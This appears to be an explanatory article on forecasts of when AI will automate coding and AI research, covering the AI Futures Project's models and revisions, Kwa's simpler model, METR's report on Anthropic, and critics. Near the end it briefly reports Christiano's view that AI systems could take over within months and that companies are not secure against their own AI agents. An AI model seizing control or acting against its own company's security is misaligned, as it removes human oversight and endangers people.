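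A commenter at Second Thoughts pointed out that in one of the project's earlier assessments, uplift was only 17% of the value *AI 2027* had predicted, while revenue was 80%. Revenue later overtook the prediction. Uplift fell short partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its level at the start of the scenario. Still, an AI company can earn as much as the scenario predicted even if AI helps its coders much less than predicted, so revenue may not be a reliable measure of coding ability.

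The forecasters adjust the combined result. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and for a possible shortage of training data, which the model doesn't treat separately. He did the same for *AI 2027*, when his model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder and he chose 2030. By August 2026, he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

### Faster research and fewer new chips

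Straight-line forecasts like these assume that progress continues at its current pace. In the full model, AI speeds up research as it takes over more of the work, but companies eventually can't add chips as fast as they do now.

Suppose the automated coder is 30 index points away and progress runs at 15 points a year, half from better methods and half from more training compute. It would then arrive in two years. If AI doubled the rate at which methods improve, progress would rise to 22.5 points a year and the wait would fall to 16 months. If compute growth also halved, the wait would be about 19 months. If compute growth halved but AI did not speed up methods, it would be 32 months. This example ignores the fact that a chip shortage would also slow the experiments that lead to better methods.

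These effects changed the dates considerably when the forecasters replaced their *AI 2027* model in December 2025. The old model overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, partly because it didn't account for each improvement making the next one harder to find. Correcting this moved the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder about two years later, and expecting slower growth in compute and staff added about another year.

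Forecasters can also easily count AI's help twice. If horizons now double every four months partly because AI is speeding up research, the trend already includes that help, and a forecaster who extends it shouldn't add the help again. The forecasting model used to double-count in roughly this way, which made its dates too early, until the AI Futures Project corrected it in August. The project also added the time needed to train a new AI model, since a better training method doesn't help until the company has trained a model with it.

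### Kwa's simpler model

All this detail makes the AI Futures Model hard to check. Kwa built a model with 8 parameters instead of 33, in about 15 hours, and METR published it in February 2026. It doesn't use time horizons. Its main quantity is the share of all AI research and development work that AI can do, *f*, which depends on effective compute, *E*:

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*H*/*E*)^*v*)

*H* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, and *v* determines how quickly AI's share, *f*, rises after that. Kwa assumes that AI does its share almost instantly, so AI multiplies research labour by 1/(1 − *f*). The extra labour speeds up improvements in training methods, which increase *E* and then *f*.

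Kwa assumes that *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, that methods were becoming five times as efficient each year, and that compute was growing 2.6-fold a year, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. If *f* started at 37.5%, and a 20-fold increase in effective compute (near the middle of Kwa's range) raises it from 50% to 73%, then reaching 99% takes about a 4.5-million-fold increase. At 13-fold a year, that takes six years, which puts 99% automation at the start of 2032.

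Kwa's full simulations, which include the help from AI and slower growth in compute after 2029, also give a median date of 2032. In the rough calculation, the date is early 2029 with the fastest rise in automation that he considers plausible and mid-2034 with the slowest. Changing the starting share from 25% to 50% moves the date by only about 15 months. Kwa likewise finds that the date depends mainly on how quickly capability turns into automation and on how fast improvements become harder to find.

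Kwa's 99% figure differs from an automated coder. It covers research as well as coding, but it leaves 1% of the work to people, and in his model AI never takes that over. It also implies a hundredfold increase in research labour, whereas Kokotajlo associates the automated coder with a coding uplift of only 20x. In Kwa's formula, a 20x uplift corresponds to automating 95% of the work, which the rough calculation puts around the start of 2030.

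Kwa deliberately made most of his assumptions conservative. He assumes that horizons don't bend upward, that AI never automates everything, and that extra work on one task can't make up for a lack of work on another. Since the model still gives 2032, he argues that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless people deliberately slow progress or it hits a wall, meaning that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030 and companies find no new way to turn spending into better models.

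Lifland thought the model gave an implausibly high probability that 99% automation would come before 2040, and Kwa agreed that he was less certain than the model's output implied. Kwa wanted to test the model against the past, but AI had automated too little research before 2025 for such a test to be informative.

Kwa built his own model partly because the AI Futures Model depends so heavily on one parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. By changing only that parameter, he could move the model's predicted arrival date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He thought time horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to settle the parameter's value, and that even rough estimates of uplift would narrow the range of dates much more.

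Kwa supported this with a calculation that assumes AI could do at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, which is an uplift of 1.6x. If the share keeps rising along the same S-shaped curve, it reaches 95% when time horizons are about 14 years long. That is much shorter than the 125 years in Lifland's settings, so Kwa thought forecasts as late as 2049 already looked less likely.

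Lifland replied that there was too little evidence about current uplift, or its trend, to expect a much narrower range. The 1.6x figure came from the forecasters' website, which listed it by mistake instead of 1.8x. Kwa conceded that they had no hard data on uplift yet. He also accepted that the tasks AI takes over later may be harder to automate than the early ones. Measuring present uplift can't rule this out. They agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better measure by the end of 2026.

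Just six months later, Lifland's group gave uplift the most weight, but the data had improved less than this change suggests. Even after its investigation at Anthropic, METR says that much of the redacted evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. In November, Lifland and colleagues also began extrapolating other trends, including AI research judgement and the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation, to forecast directly when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

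## The forecasts and why they moved

In the AI Futures Project's latest update, published on 10 November 2026, all six authors forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues had published individual forecasts for the automated coder, which can't arrive later than the SAR. Lifland's median was January 2030.

The group had already changed its dates several times, pushing them back in 2025 and bringing them forward in 2026. The milestone also changed, so medians from different years don't always refer to the same one. The August ranges in the table run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

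| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland's model | Superhuman coder | December 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | Lifland himself | Superhuman coder | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 | – |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2027 to 2085 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | – |
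| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated coder | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | About the end of 2028 | – |
| Before November 2026 | Lifland | SAR | About 2030 | – |
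| November 2026 | All six authors | SAR | Probably 2027 | – |

Some accounts put Lifland's December 2025 median in early 2032, and others put it in mid-2032. The AI Futures Project's April update gives early 2032 and is the more reliable source, because Lifland was revising his own number there. The difference of a few months is small compared with a range of almost 60 years.

### Later dates in 2025

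When *AI 2027* was published, the year in its title was already earlier than its authors' medians. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by another of the scenario's authors, reports that Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", the rapid progress expected once AI takes over AI research, moved from 2027 to 2028 between summer 2024 and publication. Other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

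They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The most likely year can be well before the median. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think there is a 65% chance that the event comes later. Astral Codex Ten suggested treating the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed, which would mean about a one-in-five chance that things go at least that fast.

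The FutureSearch forecasters who contributed to the *AI 2027* timelines were even more cautious. They had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a review they wrote later in 2025. They found that only Anthropic was putting much effort into using coding agents to speed up its own research, while other companies prioritised consumer products. That was a reasonable argument against a fast scenario in 2025, but it is weaker now that OpenAI's researchers also hand so much of their work to agents.

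In December 2025 the group replaced its model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. The difference came more from the correction for AI's help with research before full automation than from slower growth in compute and staff.

Press coverage sometimes reversed these proportions. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る*, attributed the later dates to physical limits such as power shortages, chip supply and delays in building data centres. He gave May 2031 as the new model's representative date for the automated coder. Physical limits do slow the growth of compute in the model, but most of the shift to later dates came from correcting a modelling mistake, which is not evidence about how AI itself was progressing.

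The forecasters' own medians moved less than their model's. Lifland's was already later than the old model's date, so it moved only about two years, from 2030 to early 2032. The real change was a little larger, because the automated coder is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder. The computational physicist who objected to the old model's curve had also found errors in its code earlier in 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted some of them and paid him a $500 bounty, but still said superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

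Ryan Greenblatt, who isn't part of the AI Futures Project, also lengthened his forecasts in 2025. His median for the full automation of AI research moved from about January 2032 to January 2034, and the date by which he gave it a 25% chance moved from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Corrections to the project's code can't explain his change, so the shift toward longer forecasts in 2025 had some basis in how that year's models turned out.

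Critics took the delay as a retraction. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, wrote that artificial general intelligence was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was", and that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that it probably wouldn't come this decade. Marcus also reported that a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was angry at having been misled. Marcus was right that many readers had treated one fast scenario as a prediction. But a median around 2030 leaves substantial probability on earlier years, and Kokotajlo's next two revisions returned his forecast to 2027.

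### Earlier dates in 2026

In the April revision, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by about as much, to mid-2030. METR had updated its time-horizon measurements, which now showed a faster trend, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on that trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

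A simple calculation shows how much each of Kokotajlo's changes shortens the timeline. From a horizon of 3.1 hours, reaching three working years takes 10.9 doublings, or 60 months at the old rate and 44 months at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year saves another 6 months. The new rate is a response to data, while the lower requirement is a judgement about what an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo made both changes at the same time, after using the same model, and both shortened the timeline.

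The forecasters had other reasons too. Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Some AI company researchers they respected also kept predicting that AI research would be automated sooner than the forecasters expected, and were growing more insistent. The AI Futures Project gives such opinions a little weight because, if nobody inside the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then. Optimism inside the companies is only weak evidence that one will, since some people at a large company will be optimistic regardless.

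In August the group added uplift and revenue to its methods and moved its forecasts about another half-year earlier. Kokotajlo accepted his model's date almost unchanged. Halstead, publishing a forecast for the first time, thought his model was overconfident. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. According to Lifland and colleagues, he lowered these to 60% and 80%.

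The August forecasts differ far more on how late the automated coder might arrive than on how early. The three 10th percentiles all fall within five months in the first half of 2027, while the 90th percentiles range from April 2030 to October 2070. Kokotajlo thought an automated coder was very unlikely to take more than a few years, but Lifland and Halstead both allowed for some obstacle that would delay AI for decades. News of faster progress moves the medians of forecasters like Lifland a long way because they put so much probability on very late dates.

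### The update of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues name METR's report from inside Anthropic as the biggest reason for their new forecast. They used it to estimate that AI was speeding up the company's progress by 1.7x. They published within five days and say their modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

Here they define the SAR by a choice, as they did the automated coder. It arrives at roughly the point where a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They estimated its date in several ways:

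| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending AI research judgement at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of their uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
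| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method needs no further acceleration. If AI systems would have taken two and a half years from September 2026 to match the best human researcher's judgement at the old pace of progress, they would take 15 months at twice that pace, and the SAR would arrive in December 2027. The forecasters' own calculations give July and September 2027, one using single values for their settings and the other allowing for uncertainty in them. In both cases, the faster pace is the main reason the date is so early.

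The uplift methods depend on employees' self-reports. Lifland and colleagues suspect that these reports are too high, and also that uplift will grow faster than the steady exponential they assume. These errors would shift the forecasts in opposite directions. The fourth method is based on the observation that each extra point on the Epoch index seems to add more uplift than the last. It gives December 2027 if the employees' reports are accurate, and July 2027 if there was no meaningful automation a year ago and the whole speed-up has come since. Davidson's model puts superintelligence about a year away, but only if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone, which is much of what people disagree about.

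The last method gives the earliest date but needs the most caution, because few of the August simulations had AI speeding up progress by 1.7x by November. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the dates moved later, because simulations that reach 1.7x in November have usually been growing faster than a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x over those months.

If a model gave less than a 4% chance to something that then happened, the world may be on one of the model's unusual paths, or the model may be wrong. If the model is wrong, the few simulations that match what happened are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake in the model and reached no firm conclusion. The simple extrapolations are less exposed to this problem, and most of them give the second half of 2027.

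The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use METR's estimate and several use Anthropic's own records or surveys. Anything unusual at Anthropic in 2026 would therefore affect nearly all of them. Halstead had mentioned one possibility in August, a rumour that companies had found unused gains in pretraining, which could make progress in 2026 faster than the trend but would eventually run out. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, these gains could explain only a small part of it.

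### How long AI would code without top-level judgement

The November forecasts are for the SAR, but anyone who thinks a SAR will probably arrive by the end of 2027 must also think the automated coder probably will. That puts Lifland's forecast for the automated coder at least two years earlier than his August median. Kokotajlo's August median was already November 2027, so his forecast need not have moved much.

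It also leaves little time between the two milestones. In August, Kokotajlo's medians for them were about 13 months apart, and Lifland's less than a year. (The difference between two medians isn't exactly the median gap, but it is close enough here.) The end of 2027 is less than 14 months after the November update, and that time has to cover both the wait for the automated coder and the stage after it. If the automated coder came in April 2027 and the SAR in September, people would spend just five months choosing experiments for an AI that does all their coding.

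A stage that short may be hard to see from outside. A company takes time to train a new model and learn what it can do, and the model that first replaces the coders might have a successor in training that also replaces the researchers.

This is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess in 2025 that the step from coding to research might need a scientific advance that would take people alone about five years. Research would have to go ten times as fast to fit five years of work into six months. The November forecasts are much easier to believe if no such advance is needed and judgement keeps improving with the rest of a model's abilities. The forecasters' own simulations suggest this, since the AI in them typically has a median researcher's judgement before it can do all the coding, but the evidence on judgement from outside the simulations is mixed.

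### Other forecasts after METR's report

The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. If nobody slows AI development down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027. He also asks why the forecasters needed METR's report at all. In his earlier post on the report, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x six weeks before, in its safety document for Claude Opus 5.5.

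Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, is more alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him, speaking for himself, as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. According to Zvi, Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Neither statement is a median forecast for the automated coder or the SAR. Someone can think a catastrophe within six months is plausible enough to act on and still think it probably won't happen.

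Ajeya Cotra has said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones notes that she and Christiano are married and that the people making these forecasts are a small, close-knit group. Several of them raised the alarm in the same fortnight after reading the same report, so their warnings shouldn't count as independent findings. The magazine reports that even within this group, most people expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

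OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher falls a few months after the period in which the AI Futures Project expects the SAR. Unlike the SAR, OpenAI's researcher would work under human supervision and need not match the best people. The date is also a goal, which a company may set to attract staff and investors or to focus its teams, and missing it by a year would be unremarkable. Still, the target shows that OpenAI is planning on a timescale of one or two years.

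Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, gives later dates for a broader milestone. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he puts the chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He says one of the biggest gaps in his understanding is how much AI will speed up AI research, because nobody knows what happens when a company has far more talent than computing power. The speedup could fade for lack of chips, or it could become enormous.

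### The case against 2027

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the most detailed case against the update. Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then changed his mind over the following weeks.

One of his objections applies to the November update's 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat experts at everything before 2028, but not to the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). METR studied how fast AI is taking over AI research, so its report can't show that a SAR would soon lead to AI that beats experts at everything. People who expect that step to be slow, for example because data from other fields is hard to collect, have no reason to change their minds.

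Tadepalli's point about experiment compute matters more for the coder and the researcher. METR didn't rule out experiment compute as a major cause of the acceleration. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula to calculate that if experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24x as fast with no change in AI's help. He thinks Anthropic almost certainly added chips, since researchers who get more done with AI can use more of them.

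That is probably right, but doubling the growth rate of experiment compute explains only a quarter to a third of a 1.9x acceleration. For experiment compute to have been about as important as AI, as Tadepalli expects, it would have had to grow even faster, or the acceleration would have to be smaller. If the acceleration was 1.4x, the figure METR got from models by all developers, extra compute could explain more than half of it.

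He also doubts that Anthropic's researchers work nearly as fast as they report. In his earlier explainer, they had to be seven times as fast to account for an AI speed-up of about 1.6x. Under the square-root penalty for working in parallel, making each researcher seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 times as many researchers. Anthropic should then be willing to dismiss 98% of its researchers to keep its AI, but he suspects they would disagree.

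OpenAI's researchers did answer a similar question, and their median answer was 40% of headcount. By the same arithmetic, that implies that researchers work only about 1.3x as fast and that overall progress speeds up by 10% to 12%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the alternative in OpenAI's question was an older model, GPT-5.2, so the 1.3x excludes whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. Still, that alone can't explain the gap between 1.3x and 7x. Either the two companies differ greatly or one of the methods is very inaccurate.

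Tadepalli also points to Google, whose new Gemini models have closed much of the gap among publicly released models. If AI's help with research now decided who was ahead, he argues, the companies with the best internal models should have been pulling away instead. He concedes that Google may still be behind on unreleased models. Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI and Google, where he found that agents manage much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. The strongest evidence against 2027 comes from rivals of Anthropic, the source of the strongest evidence for it. Anthropic has redacted the details that might explain the difference.

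### What a deliberate slowdown would do to the dates

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but Lifland and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought much about this and that some of them had been assuming the opposite. Part of the difference between the April and August medians may therefore come from this change in assumption rather than from progress in AI.

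The November forecasts likewise assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecasters call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so their dates are what they expect if companies and governments ignore that advice.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026 over safety concerns. Pauses like these make the automated coder arrive later than forecast, but usually by less than the length of the pause, because a company that stops one kind of training can continue other research. If every leading company stopped work on its most capable models for six months, an automated coder forecast for November 2027 might arrive around May 2028.

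The condition makes sense for anyone deciding whether to slow down, because they need to know what would happen if they didn't. It also makes the forecasts harder to test. If 2028 begins without a SAR after several pauses, the forecasters and their critics could argue for a long time about whether the pauses delayed it or the forecasts were wrong.

### How *AI 2027* has held up

The authors have graded their scenario against events as they happened. They estimated at one point that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, on 12 February 2026 according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's site. By August they put the figure at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them, and Kokotajlo used 75%.

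The written parts of the scenario varied in accuracy. Its authors think the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was very accurate. The mid-year section described China merging its AI projects into one national effort, which the authors think they would have heard about if it had happened. The scenario put the best Chinese models about six months behind the leading American ones. The Epoch index suggests a gap of four months, though the authors suspect the true gap is larger. The scenario also gave its fictional leading company security good enough to stop criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. The authors doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI meet that standard, because the companies aren't yet secure against their own AI agents.

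The overall grade deserves less trust than these particulars. The authors chose the measures and marked the results themselves, and in August they dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and compute. A critic at Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from measures not directly connected to what AI can do in the real world, such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Uplift, which is directly connected, was far behind.

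In November, the same forecasters concluded that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Within a few months, one of the scenario's weakest predictions had apparently become one of its most cautious. Uplift may have jumped, but part of the change may come from a switch in sources, since the earlier grade relied on the forecasters' own estimates of uplift and the later one on METR's work at a single company. *AI 2027* doesn't predict a superhuman coder until early 2027, so its most important prediction can't be checked yet.

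Kokotajlo's dates went from 2027 to 2028 and late 2029, then back to mid-2028 and November 2027. A forecaster who follows the evidence should move in both directions, so these revisions are evidence against the suspicion that he decided on 2027 first and held to it regardless. They don't show that he is accurate, because someone who moved their dates with each new batch of models would produce the same pattern.

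All three revisions in 2026 moved the forecasts earlier, which fits Zvi's complaint that people were slow to accept what they could already see. But three revisions are too few to prove it, because all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time even if each were equally likely to go either way.

Lifland's changes are more striking. In August he thought his old guess of 2030 for the superhuman coder looked better than his model's forecast of December 2028. By November he expected the SAR, which demands more skill at choosing experiments, before either date. His August range for the automated coder began in June 2027, so he had considered arrival that year possible but unlikely. METR's report, from which Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, did the most to change that view. If Anthropic's promised analysis or METR's next measurement puts AI's contribution nearer 1.2x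 than 1.7x, his median could shift later by years.
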